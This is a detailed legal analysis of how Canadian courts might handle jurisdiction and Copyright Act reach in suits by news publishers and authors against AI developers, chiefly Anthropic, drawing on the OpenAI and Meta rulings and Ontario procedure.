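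Two countries might then demand royalties for the same stream. Justice Binnie accepted that possibility and thought governments should deal with it by treaty, as they do when two countries tax the same income. Justice LeBel, who wrote Van Breda eight years later, would have kept the Copyright Board's rule. He worried, among other things, that a test based partly on where listeners are would encourage companies to monitor what people do online.

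Barry Sookman quotes the 2004 decision in his comment on the first OpenAI ruling, but his endnote mistakenly cites another SOCAN case, from 2012. That case also matters here, and it was about the music in downloaded video games. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a company that delivers a permanent copy of a game over the internet does not "communicate" the music in it. The delivery is much like mailing the customer a disc, so only the right to reproduce the music is at stake.

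A crawler that saves an article does roughly what a customer does when downloading a game, so under the reasoning of the 2012 case, scraping is reproduction, not communication. This supports Sookman's objection to applying the 2004 test to scraping.

Another problem with treating scraping as communication is that the newspaper's own server sends the article when a crawler requests it. If anyone is communicating the article at that point, it is the newspaper, which has the right to do so. The publishers are complaining about what the company did with the article after receiving it.

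### Where copying takes place

The main appeal decision on copying is *Sirius Canada Inc. v. CMRRA/SODRAC Inc.* (2010), a case about satellite radio. The Canadian services carried channels whose songs had been copied onto servers in the United States. Organisations that collect reproduction royalties argued that the services should pay for those copies because they had authorised them from Canada. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this argument because authorising a copy infringes copyright only if making the copy would itself infringe the Act, and making the copies in the United States did not.

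The Federal Court followed the same approach in 2024 in *Maier Estate v. Bulger*, a dispute between the estate of the street photographer Vivian Maier and a Toronto gallery owner. Sookman draws on these two cases for the strict rule that only the location of the new copy matters.

The Federal Court of Appeal decided Sirius, so Justice Gagné, as a Federal Court judge, had to follow it on any point it decided. An Ontario judge would not have to, but would need a good reason to depart from it. If Ontario adopted a different rule, the federal Copyright Act would cover a copy made in Oregon when the owner sued in the Superior Court but not when the owner sued in the Federal Court.

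The Act's wording also supports the strict rule. Section 27(2) prohibits certain dealings in infringing copies, such as selling them or importing them for sale, by someone who knows or should know that they infringe. It also covers a copy that "would infringe copyright if it had been made in Canada". Parliament would hardly have needed those words if copies made outside Canada already infringed Canadian copyright.

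The best argument against the strict rule is that it lets a developer choose which country's law applies. A company in Toronto could rent computers in Virginia, train a model there on every newspaper in Canada, and sell the model to customers in Toronto, and the training would still fall outside the Canadian Act. A judge who found that result absurd could borrow from the 2004 SOCAN decision and ask whether the whole process had a real and substantial connection with Canada. That would be a bold step for a trial judge, given Sirius.

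The European Union addressed the problem in its AI Act, whose preamble states that developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. Canada has no equivalent, and adopting one looks like a choice for Parliament more than for a judge.

Canadian writers still have some protection under the strict rule, because American copyright law covers Canadian works too. A novelist from Halifax can sue in California over copying in California. But American law has a broad defence of fair use. Meta won on that defence in June 2025 against a group of authors suing over Llama, largely because they offered little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. So where the training took place can decide whether a writer has to overcome fair use or Canada's defence of fair dealing, which applies only to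 certain purposes, such as research, education and news reporting.

### One article, from Toronto to Ottawa

Suppose a Toronto newspaper publishes a story about Ottawa's budget. An American developer scrapes the story, trains a model on it in Oregon, and later fetches it again to answer a question from someone in Ottawa.

| Step | Location | Does the Act arguably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper stores the story on its server | Toronto | Yes, but the newspaper owns the story and infringes nothing |
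| A crawler gets the story, and the developer saves it | Toronto to Oregon | Probably not to the saved copy |
| The developer trains a model on the story | Oregon | Probably not |
| After a user's question, the developer's system fetches the story again | Toronto to Oregon | Probably not to the fetched copy |
| The system sends an answer that includes part of the story | Oregon to Ottawa | Yes, if the answer contains a substantial part of the newspaper's wording |

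The newspaper would have a stronger argument about scraping if the crawler had first saved the story on a machine in Montreal, because there would then be a copy in Canada. If the story was behind a paywall, the newspaper could also allege circumvention. Sirius and Maier Estate were about copies, so they do not settle where someone circumvents a digital lock. The developer would say that it did everything from Oregon. The newspaper could reply that the lock was in Toronto, and that a thief who opens a Toronto safe by remote control has broken into a safe in Toronto. The newspaper's argument seems better, because otherwise the Act would protect Canadian paywalls only from attacks from inside the country.

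The developer makes many more copies during training as it cleans the text, splits it into small pieces and moves it between machines. All of this happens in Oregon, so the number of copies is irrelevant under the strict rule.

The result could change if the developer put the finished model on a server in Toronto. If the model can produce the budget story nearly word for word, the newspaper could argue that it contains a copy of the story, even though the copy is stored as numbers rather than readable text. Installing the model in Toronto would then make a new copy in Canada, regardless of what had happened in Oregon. Section 27(2) might also apply if the developer had brought the model into Canada to sell it. It would be less useful against a developer that kept the model in Oregon and sold access over the internet, since no copy would have entered Canada.

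Llama raises this issue more directly than most models because Meta published versions of it for anyone to download, so there are surely copies on computers in Canada. The authors would still have to prove that Llama contains a substantial part of their books and that Meta is responsible for copies that other people downloaded.

The answer on the user's screen is the easiest step to connect with Canada, because the 2004 SOCAN decision covers communications received here. The newspaper's difficulty at this step is proving infringement. Copyright protects the reporter's wording but not the facts, so an answer can include the fact that property taxes will rise by 3.9% without infringing. The newspaper would need to show that the answer used a substantial part of what the reporter wrote.

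The Act also requires that the communication be "to the public", and the Supreme Court of Canada has considered one-to-one messages twice. In 2004 it held that a law library did not communicate a work to the public by faxing a single copy to one lawyer. In 2012 it held that a music service did communicate a song to the public by streaming it to many customers, even though each got a separate stream. An AI model's answer could look like the fax if one person asks about an obscure planning decision, but more like the stream if 5,000 people ask about the budget and all get the same three paragraphs from the newspaper.

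### How a court can have jurisdiction over a claim that fails

If the newspaper sues in Ontario over every step, the answer sent to Ottawa should be enough to show a good arguable case that the developer committed a tort in the province. Under Van Breda, a court that has jurisdiction over a dispute must hear all of it, so the claim about training goes ahead alongside the claim about the answer. The judge may later decide that the Act does not cover training in Oregon and reject that part, but the court would still have had jurisdiction over it.

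The judge would need jurisdiction over the developer to make a binding decision on whether the Act covers the training. Without jurisdiction, the newspaper could still argue in another Canadian court that the Act applies, even after a ruling that it does not.

It may seem surprising that the authors' claim could fail so early, because the plain and obvious test is generous to plaintiffs and judges are often reluctant to strike claims that raise new questions. If Justice Gagné struck the claim for disclosing no reasonable cause of action, she must have thought it had no reasonable chance of success, even on the authors' own version of the facts. That would be a more useful precedent for Anthropic than a ruling that depended on Meta's evidence, because Anthropic could rely on it without showing that its operations resemble Meta's.

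But the publishers' claim also covers retrieval and paywalls, so a judge who agreed with Justice Gagné about training could strike that part and let the rest continue.

### The suits in British Columbia and Quebec

Entangled Text reports that authors still have similar suits against Meta in provincial courts in British Columbia and Quebec, and that Meta made the same argument about location at a hearing in October, apparently in Quebec. The Federal Court's ruling does not bind judges in either province.

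The British Columbia claim includes allegations that might survive even if the training allegation fails. *Canadian author files class action against Meta* (Singh, 2025) describes the suit that the author J.B. MacKinnon filed against Meta and Facebook Canada on 16 April 2025, two days after the date on the Clare file. MacKinnon alleges that Meta downloaded millions of pirated books, including three of his own. He also alleges that Meta pursued licensing deals with publishers in March and April 2023 but then decided, with Mark Zuckerberg's approval, to keep using pirated copies.

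MacKinnon also alleges that Meta got books through BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually send pieces of it to other users at the same time. If Meta sent parts of a book to someone in Vancouver, that person's computer made a copy in Canada, and Meta helped to make it. This allegation has a much better chance of falling under the Act than one about training in the United States. MacKinnon would need evidence that Meta sent pieces to people in Canada, which may be hard to find years later.

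He also asks for a narrower order than the publishers do. It would only stop Meta from making the models available in British Columbia, and to get it he would still have to prove that Meta had infringed Canadian copyright.

The law firm Siskinds filed another proposed class action in British Columbia on 2 July 2025, against Meta and other defendants. The claim alleges that they trained models on protected works without consent and created products that "reproduce or mimic" those works. The word "reproduce" could help the authors, because it suggests a complaint about the models' output as well as their training. Siskinds says the case is in its early stages.

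Other technology companies face similar claims. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI class actions in Canada* describes one author in Quebec and another in British Columbia who have each brought four proposed class actions against the same technology companies. Judges in both provinces may therefore have to decide several times whether the Act covers training abroad, and they could disagree with one another as well as with the Federal Court.

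Quebec shows why jurisdiction and the reach of the Copyright Act are separate questions. Its Civil Code lets a court take jurisdiction when the plaintiff suffered an injury in the province. A writer in Trois-Rivières who lost income at home may therefore be able to sue an American company in Quebec on a basis that would fail in Ontario, where the place of the loss does not count. But the Act is federal and applies in the same way in both provinces, so the writer would still face the same argument about where Meta made its copies.

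*NHK Spring Co., Ltd. v. Cheung*, a price-fixing case at the Supreme Court of Canada, could also influence how judges approach these suits. It is about whether Canadian competition law and Canadian courts can reach a conspiracy abroad that allegedly raised prices for buyers in Canada. CIPPIC (2026), an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, filed arguments in June about how courts should decide where a tort committed through digital technology takes place. Meta also applied to take part in the appeal, according to the Court's docket. A broad ruling for the buyers would help plaintiffs who argue that Canadian law should apply to foreign conduct that causes harm in Canada. It would not necessarily change the rule in Sirius, because a price-fixing agreement can affect buyers in many countries at once, while a copy of a book is made in one place.

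## Anthropic's links to Ontario compared with OpenAI's

On the public evidence, Anthropic's connection with Ontario looks about as strong as OpenAI's. Anthropic has paying customers in the province, and in 2026 it began to hire staff in Canada. Justice Kimmel did not need to find that OpenAI had done the same. The publishers' argument is weakest on where the copying took place. They alleged that OpenAI stored its models in Toronto, but no similar allegation appears in news coverage of their claim against Anthropic.

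### What the OpenAI rulings settle for another defendant

A Superior Court judge must follow the Court of Appeal on the points of law that the appeal judges needed to decide. If they held that a company carries on business in Ontario when it signs up paying customers there over the internet, the judge hearing Anthropic's objection would have to apply that rule, and the publishers would only have to show that Anthropic has such customers. If the appeal judges relied only on the alleged copies in Toronto, their ruling would help the publishers much less against Anthropic, which may keep no copies there. Judges usually respect an appeal court's considered remarks on other points too, but they are freer to depart from them.

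Findings of fact about OpenAI do not bind Anthropic, which was not a party and could not question the witnesses. Evidence that OpenAI crawled Canadian websites proves nothing about Anthropic's crawlers. Anthropic also cannot rely on the testimony of OpenAI's engineers that they trained their models outside Ontario, and would need its own witnesses on that point.

Justice Kimmel's 2025 decision is less binding than an appeal ruling because she sits on the same court as the judge who would hear the claim against Anthropic. In *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a trial judge should normally follow an earlier decision of the same court. The narrow exceptions are decisions that a later appeal ruling has undermined, decisions that overlooked a binding authority, and decisions that the judge had to make without time for full consideration.

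Anthropic could try the second exception, since Justice Kimmel did not mention Chevron or H.M.B. Holdings. It would have to show that those cases would have changed the result, which is doubtful because both were about a company's general presence in a province. If the Court of Appeal addressed them on 13 November, the judge would have to follow what it said.

The Federal Court's ruling on Meta may persuade an Ontario judge but does not bind one. It deals more with the reach of the Copyright Act than with a court's authority over Anthropic.

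### The two companies side by side

The table compares what the publishers alleged or Justice Kimmel found about OpenAI with what is publicly known about Anthropic.

| Possible link | OpenAI | Anthropic | Strength against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office in Ontario | None | None for the American parent; unclear for the Canadian subsidiary | Weak for the parent |
| Customers | Advertised to people in Ontario and made contracts with them | Has offered Claude in Canada since June 2024, with paid plans | Strong |
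| Customers' prompts | Used them to improve its models | Has used those of consenting consumers since autumn 2025 | Moderate |
| Staff | Not among the facts the judge relied on | Hired policy staff in Canada in 2026 and advertised sales and engineering jobs | Potentially strong, but recent |
| Copies in Ontario | Allegedly stored models at a Microsoft data centre in Toronto | Buys computing power from Google, which has AI infrastructure in Ontario | Weak so far |
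| Retrieval | Allegedly drew on an additional data set to answer prompts | Allegedly scrapes articles in response to prompts | Fairly strong |
| Website terms | Arguably accepted them by visiting the sites | Faces the same allegation | Uncertain |

The publishers need only one recognised link for the American parent, so a weak row doesn't cancel a strong one.

### Customers

Anthropic opened Claude to people and businesses in Canada on 5 June 2024 and sold paid plans from the start. In July 2026, the company reported that Canadians used its technology at four times the expected rate per person (Hemmadi, 2026, *Anthropic commits $10M worth of Claude to Canadian research centres*). That figure is for the whole country, but nearly two in five Canadians live in Ontario.

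Anthropic has also sought out specific organisations in the province. Hemmadi lists eight institutions that were each to receive $1 million in support, mainly credits for using Claude. Four are in Ontario: the Vector Institute, the University of Toronto and the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, all in Toronto, and CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa.

The publishers' best argument is that these relationships make Anthropic resemble Google in *Equustek*, because Anthropic collects text with crawlers, trains Claude on text, and charges people in Ontario to use Claude.

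Anthropic would answer that these links are virtual, and that the Supreme Court of Canada has repeatedly required an actual presence. It could add that a bank's subscription to Claude is unrelated to a newspaper's complaint about scraping. The Coinbase ruling would support Anthropic's position, since the Court of Appeal refused to base jurisdiction on the use of a global platform from Ontario.

The second part of that answer is less convincing because the publishers say their articles helped make the product the bank is paying for, so the sale is part of the conduct they are suing over. On the first part, an objection from Anthropic would depend heavily on what the Court of Appeal decided about online business. The title of JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem* fairly describes Justice Kimmel's approach, but the appeal judges could have upheld her result without adopting that approach.

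Anthropic could also argue that it was doing no business in Ontario when it allegedly infringed the publishers' copyright by training its early models. It released the first Claude models in 2023, and it trained those models and the Claude 3 family before it opened the service to Canadians. This argument would be stronger if the publishers were suing only over those models, but their claim also covers Anthropic's continuing conduct, and a court with jurisdiction over a dispute hears all of it.

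The use of customers' prompts is a weaker link to Ontario for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI. Anthropic did not normally train its models on consumers' conversations until autumn 2025, when it changed its terms to allow training on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who permit it. The change did not cover business customers. People in Ontario have therefore supplied some of Anthropic's training material, but for a shorter time than they did for OpenAI.

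Canadian trademarks and Canada's data centre framework would add little as links to Ontario. Justice Kimmel mentioned OpenAI's Canadian trademarks, and the publishers could search the public register for Anthropic's, but a registration proves little about Ontario. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada's new data centre framework* (Nichols, 2026) reported that both companies had signed the framework, agreeing not to pass electricity costs on to consumers. Signing it shows an interest in Canada but doesn't connect either company to the province.

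### Staff and the Canadian subsidiary

Anthropic's recent hiring could help the publishers, because the list of OpenAI's activities included nothing similar. *Anthropic wants to add 'gigawatts' of AI compute in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company hired Jacob Glick from Amazon as its head of public policy for Canada. Anthropic had also recently hired a former Uber lobbyist, and it was advertising for engineers and for salespeople to serve financial companies.

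Canada's largest banks run their businesses mainly from Toronto, so at least some of those salespeople would probably work there. An employee who meets customers in Toronto every week is an actual presence in the ordinary sense. If the publishers could prove Anthropic had such employees, they would not need a judge to extend the law to companies that operate only online.

Anthropic's best reply is that the hires came too late. The publishers sued on 6 October 2026, about two months after Glick's appointment, and unfilled positions do not count as employees. A few weeks of recruitment might not amount to the sustained business activity that Chevron requires for general presence. The lobbying is also weaker evidence than sales would be, because it did not involve Ontario's government or customers. Hemmadi reports that people acting for Anthropic registered in April to approach officials in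 Alberta and also met federal officials.

The publishers would also have to show which company employs these people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives the parent's legal name as Anthropic, PBC. An Ontario judge would have to consider this Delaware corporation separately from the Canadian subsidiary.

If the subsidiary has its head office in Toronto, the Superior Court would have jurisdiction over it, even if it had little or nothing to do with Claude's training. Its better defence would be that it did nothing wrong. It is unlikely to have scraped newspapers if it only employs salespeople, particularly if Anthropic set it up after most of the alleged copying.

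If the subsidiary instead had its head office in Calgary and no staff or customers in Ontario, it could ask the judge to remove it from the case for the same reason as OpenAI's four investment companies. The publishers would not have connected it to both Ontario and the alleged conduct.

Neither outcome decides whether the parent stays in the case. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 named Anthropic, PBC as the company that contracted with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which would include those in Ontario. If that is still true, the parent contracts with Ontario customers directly, and the publishers don't need to rely on the subsidiary. Contracts with local customers kept Airbnb's American company in the British Columbia case.

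Anthropic might have moved its Canadian contracts to the subsidiary since then. If so, the publishers would have to show that the parent does business in Ontario through the subsidiary, or rely on the alleged infringement instead. They could also use Justice Kimmel's reasoning that some OpenAI parent companies profited from what their subsidiaries did in the province. The Anthropic case is simpler in this respect because the publishers have sued two companies, compared with ten in the OpenAI case.

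### Copies and answers

The claim against Anthropic is better designed than the one against OpenAI to resist OpenAI's argument that the publishers objected only to copying for training. According to The Canadian Press, the new claim alleges that Anthropic scrapes articles "on an ongoing basis in response to user prompts", which would be hard to describe as copying for training.

The publishers could also produce their own evidence about retrieval. Someone in Toronto could ask Claude about twenty recent stories, save the answers and compare them with the articles. The publishers' server logs could show whether Claude-User, the tool that fetches pages for users, had visited when each question was asked. If an answer repeated several paragraphs of an article, the publishers would have a good arguable case that Anthropic had sent protected text to someone in Ontario, even if they didn't know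 where Anthropic keeps its computers.

Anthropic could reply that Claude-User works like a browser, because it opens a page only when a person wants to know what is there. It could also argue that Claude gives people facts in its own words and links to the source, and that this does not infringe copyright. This would be a serious defence at trial, but at the jurisdiction stage it would matter mainly if the publishers could not show examples of copied wording.

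But retrieval covers a shorter period than training. Anthropic made web search available to paying users worldwide in May 2025, about 17 months before the publishers sued, while the publishers' tally of works starts in 2021. A story from 2022 belongs in the retrieval claim only if Claude later fetched it for a user, and few people ask about routine news from four years ago. So retrieval may be the publishers' best argument for jurisdiction in Ontario even if training accounts for most of the money they want.

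The publishers seem to have less evidence about where Anthropic makes or keeps copies than they had for OpenAI. The Canadian Press quotes the new claim's allegation that Anthropic "accesses and copies" text from the internet and the publishers' websites, but neither it nor PayAuthors reports any allegation about a data centre.

The publishers could look for a link to Ontario among Anthropic's suppliers. The company has mostly bought computing power from other firms, according to Hemmadi. One is Google, which has AI infrastructure in Ontario and Quebec. Another is Fluidstack, which serves some clients from data centres in British Columbia. That doesn't show that any of these sites holds a copy of Claude, because a company can rent computers from Google without using the ones in Toronto.

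Amazon has offered some Claude models through its cloud service from data centres near Montreal. Copies of the models stored there could matter greatly under the Copyright Act because they would be in Canada, but they would do little to connect the dispute with Ontario. Anthropic might also argue that Amazon made the copies. The publishers could answer that Anthropic supplied the models and authorised Amazon to install them.

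Anthropic's first data centre lease in Canada also can't show that it was doing business in Ontario in October 2026, because the site is at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, and Anthropic did not yet occupy it. Reuters' *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center* (2026) dates the announcement to 16 October, ten days after the publishers filed their claim. The Canadian Press' *Anthropic needs rapid growth to keep up spending* (2026) says the lease is expected to begin in 2027.

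The lease could still hurt Anthropic later in the case. Its best answer to the training claim may be that it made its copies in the United States. If it trains a model on the publishers' articles at Point Tupper in 2028, it will lose that defence for that model. Even running Claude there could weaken its position if a court decides that a model contains copies of articles it can reproduce. Anthropic's wider plans increase the risk. Hemmadi reports that one of its job advertisements refers to bringing "gigawatts of compute online in Canada", starting in Alberta.

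### Website terms

In both suits, the publishers make much the same contract allegation and face much the same obstacles to proving that a crawler's visit formed a contract in Ontario.

The publishers have some evidence specific to Anthropic. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit crawling or scraping its services without permission, and the court in Century 21 gave weight to similar terms on the scrapers' own website.

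Both sides could use an incident from July 2024. The repair website iFixit complained that ClaudeBot, which collects training material, had visited its site almost a million times in a day. iFixit's terms prohibited using its content to train AI. The visits stopped after iFixit added an instruction to robots.txt.

The publishers could say that Anthropic knew from then on, at the latest, that some sites' terms prohibited what it was doing. They could add that if it kept sending crawlers without checking any site's terms, it chose not to find out what those terms prohibited. Anthropic could say the incident shows that its crawler follows a site's instructions when they are given through the right channel, and that publishers therefore had an easy way to stop it.

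The publishers' robots.txt files will therefore matter a good deal. If a newspaper blocked ClaudeBot in 2023 and the crawler stayed away, the newspaper cannot rely on later visits to show that Anthropic accepted its terms. It might still have a claim over articles that Anthropic got from someone else's archive, but Anthropic would not have accepted the newspaper's terms by using another site. If the crawler kept coming despite the block, the publishers would have a much stronger argument about Anthropic's conduct, but it still would not be obvious that a contract existed.

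A judge could accept this link under the "good arguable case" standard, as Justice Kimmel did in the OpenAI motion, but the publishers would be unwise to depend on it. The stricter pleading rule from Sinclair was only months old at the time of that decision, and a later judge may apply it more firmly.

### Whether Anthropic could rebut the links

Anthropic could argue slightly more persuasively than OpenAI that only a minor part of the dispute took place in Ontario. With no alleged copy in Toronto, it could describe the case as being about engineers in California who trained a model on American computers. It could then argue that a handful of answers to Ontario users should not give an Ontario court jurisdiction over all of that work.

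Anthropic has sold Claude in Ontario for more than two years. Unlike the Italian boat companies in *Sinclair*, it chose to do business with people in the province. It knows where its subscribers live, at least well enough to bill them, and it had heard complaints from publishers and authors before it entered the Canadian market.

Any rebuttal would be strongest if the publishers established only the link based on their website terms, since a contract formed by a crawler is little evidence of where the real dispute lies. It would be weak against a combination of Ontario customers, Ontario publishers and answers that reproduce Ontario journalism.

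Anthropic has won an argument about personal jurisdiction before. Music publishers first sued it in Tennessee, in a case that Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* dates to October 2023. In June 2024 the judge ruled that his court lacked personal jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to northern California. That ruling applied American constitutional law, so it has little weight in Ontario, but it suggests that Anthropic is willing to contest where it is sued even when it will have to defend the same claim elsewhere.

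### California or Ontario

If Anthropic lost on jurisdiction, it could still rely on forum non conveniens and try to show that an American court, probably in northern California, was clearly more appropriate.

Anthropic's best argument is the location of witnesses. The people who chose Claude's training data and designed its crawlers are probably in or near San Francisco, along with the company's records. Key engineers may have left the company before a trial. An American judge can compel a former employee in California to testify, but an Ontario judge would need an American court's help to do so.

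But the publishers would have many witnesses of their own in Ontario. They have to prove who owns the articles, how their paywalls worked, what their terms said when the crawlers accessed their sites, and how much they lost. Ownership alone could take a lot of evidence because newspapers print freelance work and agency stories alongside their reporters' articles. Most of Anthropic's records are presumably electronic, so they are easier to move than the publishers' witnesses.

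Anthropic could also cite its American cases. Music Business Worldwide describes a second suit by the music publishers. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that units of Sony Music and Warner Music filed another in northern California on 28 August 2026. Judges there are already learning how Claude works, and a company that has collected its training records for one lawsuit would prefer not to explain them again in another country.

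The American suits would not decide whether Anthropic infringed a Toronto newspaper's Canadian copyright, because they involve other plaintiffs, other works and American copyright law. The parties could save some effort by reusing documents and testimony from those suits, if the courts allow it, but they could do this wherever the Canadian case is heard.

The Toronto Star's decision to sue another AI developer in the United States is more awkward for the publishers. In February 2025, the Star joined a group of mostly American publishers in suing Cohere, which has its headquarters in Toronto, in a federal court in New York. Anthropic could reasonably ask why the Star can't also sue it in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

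The Star would answer that it sued Cohere over American copyright and is suing Anthropic over Canadian copyright. The other five plaintiffs were not part of the Cohere suit. That suit therefore weakens any claim that litigating in the United States would be a hardship, but it doesn't show that California is the better place for this dispute.

The governing law favours Ontario, as it did in the OpenAI case. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the application of some copyright doctrines to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved by U.S. and non-U.S. courts" (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). A California judge would have to rely on expert evidence about how a Canadian court might rule, and no Canadian appeal court could correct a mistake.

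Moving the case could also cost the publishers statutory damages if they had to replace their Canadian claim with an American one. American law generally denies these damages for works that the owner had not registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began. Canadian law has no such condition. This point helps the publishers only a little, given Justice LeBel's caution about lost legal advantages.

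The Court of Appeal has tended to reject these arguments when the alleged wrong happened in Ontario. In June 2026 it dismissed an appeal by an offshore trust company in *Bridging Finance Inc. v. Sharpe*. According to a summary by the Ontario Bar Association (OBA), the company disputed jurisdiction and argued that Ontario was the wrong forum, but the alleged fraud took place in the province and the contract was made there. Anthropic's case is less clear-cut because much of what it allegedly did took place in the United States.

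### Other Canadian suits against Anthropic

*Anthropic IPO filing lists a Canada-based risk* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists four copyright actions in Canada by authors and news publishers. The publishers' suit was the first by news organisations against Anthropic, so authors probably brought the other three. One of these is a proposed class action in British Columbia by J.B. MacKinnon, who has also sued Meta there.

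McLauchlan quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic "disputes the allegations of wrongdoing" and will defend itself vigorously, but mentions no objection to any court's jurisdiction. The statement doesn't prevent Anthropic from raising one. Companies routinely tell investors such things whether they plan to contest jurisdiction, the claim itself or both.

A jurisdiction ruling in an author's case in British Columbia or Quebec would not bind an Ontario judge, and those provinces have different rules. The authors' cases also involve books, many of which Anthropic allegedly got from pirate libraries, so the judges may not have to decide whether Anthropic accepted a newspaper's terms by crawling its site.

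The Vancouver and Montreal cases could still affect Anthropic's argument about convenience. If Anthropic has to produce training records and send witnesses to either city anyway, moving only the Toronto case to California would save it much less trouble.

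## How and when Anthropic could object

Anthropic has to object to personal jurisdiction before it starts to defend the claim, or it may lose the right to object. The Government of Ontario's *Rules of Civil Procedure* (1990) set out most of the procedure. The Courts of Justice Act gives courts a general power to halt a case and determines which court hears an appeal.

### Whether the rules changed in 2026

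Ontario has been planning to rewrite its civil rules since 2022, but the rewrite has not reached the rules that matter here. On 28 May, the province's attorney general, Downey, and a former chief justice of the Superior Court, Morawetz, promised in *Statement* (2026) to make changes in stages, starting with practical ones such as simpler ways to begin a case and serve documents. They also promised to tell lawyers before any change took effect. On 30 November, Semple (2026) asked in *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario* whether the project would end "with a whimper".

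The Government of Ontario's 2026 amendments were more modest. *O. Reg. 2/26* (2026) deals with the county in which a case starts, and *O. Reg. 3/26* (2026) deals with forms. Since 1 September, *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026) has required lawyers to certify that every quotation from an authority in their written arguments is accurate. None of these amendments changes how to sue a foreign company or how the company can object.

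One proposal would let plaintiffs deliver a claim by e-mail, but it covers only service within Canada, according to Lerners' *Simplifying Service in Ontario Civil Litigation* (2026). It would therefore not help the publishers serve Anthropic in San Francisco.

### Serving the claim in San Francisco

The publishers can serve Anthropic in the United States without a judge's permission if their claim fits a category in rule 17.02. Several categories could apply: a tort committed in Ontario, a contract made or broken there, a defendant that carries on business there, or a request for an injunction against conduct there. In their claim, the publishers must name the category they rely on and state the supporting facts.

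These categories overlap with the Van Breda links, but valid service does not prove that the court has jurisdiction. A request for an injunction, for example, can justify service but is not one of the four links.

Ontario has also repealed two categories that would have helped the publishers. The first covered damage suffered in Ontario from a wrong committed elsewhere. The second covered a foreign company that was a "necessary or proper party" to a case against someone in the province. Without the second, the publishers can't bring in the American parent merely because they have served a subsidiary in Toronto.

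The United States belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court documents abroad. The publishers can deliver the claim through the official American authority or by another method that both the treaty and Ontario's rules allow, such as leaving it with a company officer. Anthropic's lawyer could also accept the claim by signing and dating a copy.

### Objecting without accepting the court's authority

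Under rule 17.06, a company served with a claim outside Ontario can ask a judge to set aside the service or stay the case. It can make both requests in one motion, as Barry Sookman reports OpenAI did. Making the motion does not in itself mean accepting the court's jurisdiction (attornment), but the company must make it before delivering a defence or a notice of intent to defend.

A notice of intent to defend is a short form that gives a defendant ten more days to prepare a defence. If Anthropic delivered one to gain time, it could no longer bring a motion under rule 17.06 as of right, though a judge might let it withdraw the notice.

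Asking for a decision on the merits can also amount to attornment. In *Wolfe v. Pickar* (2011), the Court of Appeal said that a party accepts the court's authority if it goes beyond contesting personal jurisdiction and forum non conveniens. Anthropic could safely cross-examine the publishers' witnesses about its links to Ontario. A demand for ten years of advertising accounts would be harder to justify, because the accounts would help Anthropic dispute damages but have little bearing on jurisdiction.

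Anthropic could object to subject-matter jurisdiction under rule 21.01(3), even after attornment. Given the OpenAI rulings, however, it would have little to argue unless a statute or agreement keeps this claim out of the Superior Court, and none is apparent.

The Canadian subsidiary may have to object in a different way, because rule 17.06 does not cover a company that receives the claim in Ontario. It could ask for a stay under section 106 of the Courts of Justice Act, which lets a judge halt any case on terms the judge considers just. Judges use this power sparingly. The first judge in Chevron found that he had jurisdiction but stayed the case under section 106 without anyone asking him to, and the Court of Appeal reversed the stay.

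### The dates that depend on service

*Anthropic sued by major Canadian news publishers for copyright claims* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives the filing date as 6 October, but news reports do not give the date the publishers served Anthropic. Under the Government of Ontario's rules, the publishers have six months from the date the court issues the claim to serve it. If the court issued it the day they filed it, the deadline is 6 April 2027.

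A defendant then has 40 days to deliver a defence if it received the claim in the United States, or 20 days if in Ontario. The table gives the resulting deadlines, with any that fall on a weekend moved to Monday.

| Date of service | Deadline for the American parent | Deadline for the subsidiary, if served in Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026, the earliest possible | 16 November 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
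| 1 December 2026, as an example | 11 January 2027 | 21 December 2026 |
| 6 April 2027, the last day | 17 May 2027 | 26 April 2027 |

Rule 17.06 sets no separate deadline for objecting, so these are the relevant dates. If Anthropic missed one, it could still respond late until the publishers had the court's registrar note it in default. It would then be treated as having admitted the facts in the claim, and could not defend without the publishers' consent or a judge's permission. Lawyers in large cases usually agree on a timetable instead of seeking a default, so the lack of any reported objection by 5 December shows little about Anthropic's plans.

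OpenAI's objection is the best guide to how long a dispute over jurisdiction would take. Justice Kimmel ruled 344 days after the publishers filed their claim. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal 371 days later, on the date BNN Bloomberg reported the result. At the same pace, Anthropic would get a first ruling in mid-September 2027 and an appeal ruling around 20 September 2028. An application for leave to the Supreme Court of Canada could add most of another year.

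Anthropic's motion might go faster than OpenAI's, because there are two defendants instead of ten and the judge would have the OpenAI rulings to work from. An appeal would probably still go directly to the Court of Appeal, because Ontario courts treat a refusal to give up jurisdiction as a final order.

### What the evidence would reveal

To show that it did little in Ontario, Anthropic would have to disclose where it does its work. OpenAI faced the same problem, and asked Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to seal part of its evidence before she heard the main motion. According to the summary of her ruling, OpenAI wanted to protect detailed organisational charts, the technical workings of its crawlers, the locations of its training and inference systems (inference means running a finished model), its costs, and its licensing arrangements.

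James Sherwood, of OpenAI's legal staff, gave evidence that rivals such as Google and Amazon could exploit these details. The publishers did not oppose sealing but insisted that OpenAI prove it was necessary. To get the sealing order, OpenAI had to show that openness posed a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative would prevent that risk, and that the order's benefits outweighed its harm to open justice.

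Justice Kimmel accepted that fair competition was a public interest as well as OpenAI's own interest. It also helped that the request covered only particular excerpts and one whole document. The public could still read most of the record, and the publishers' designated representatives could see the sealed parts under protective conditions.

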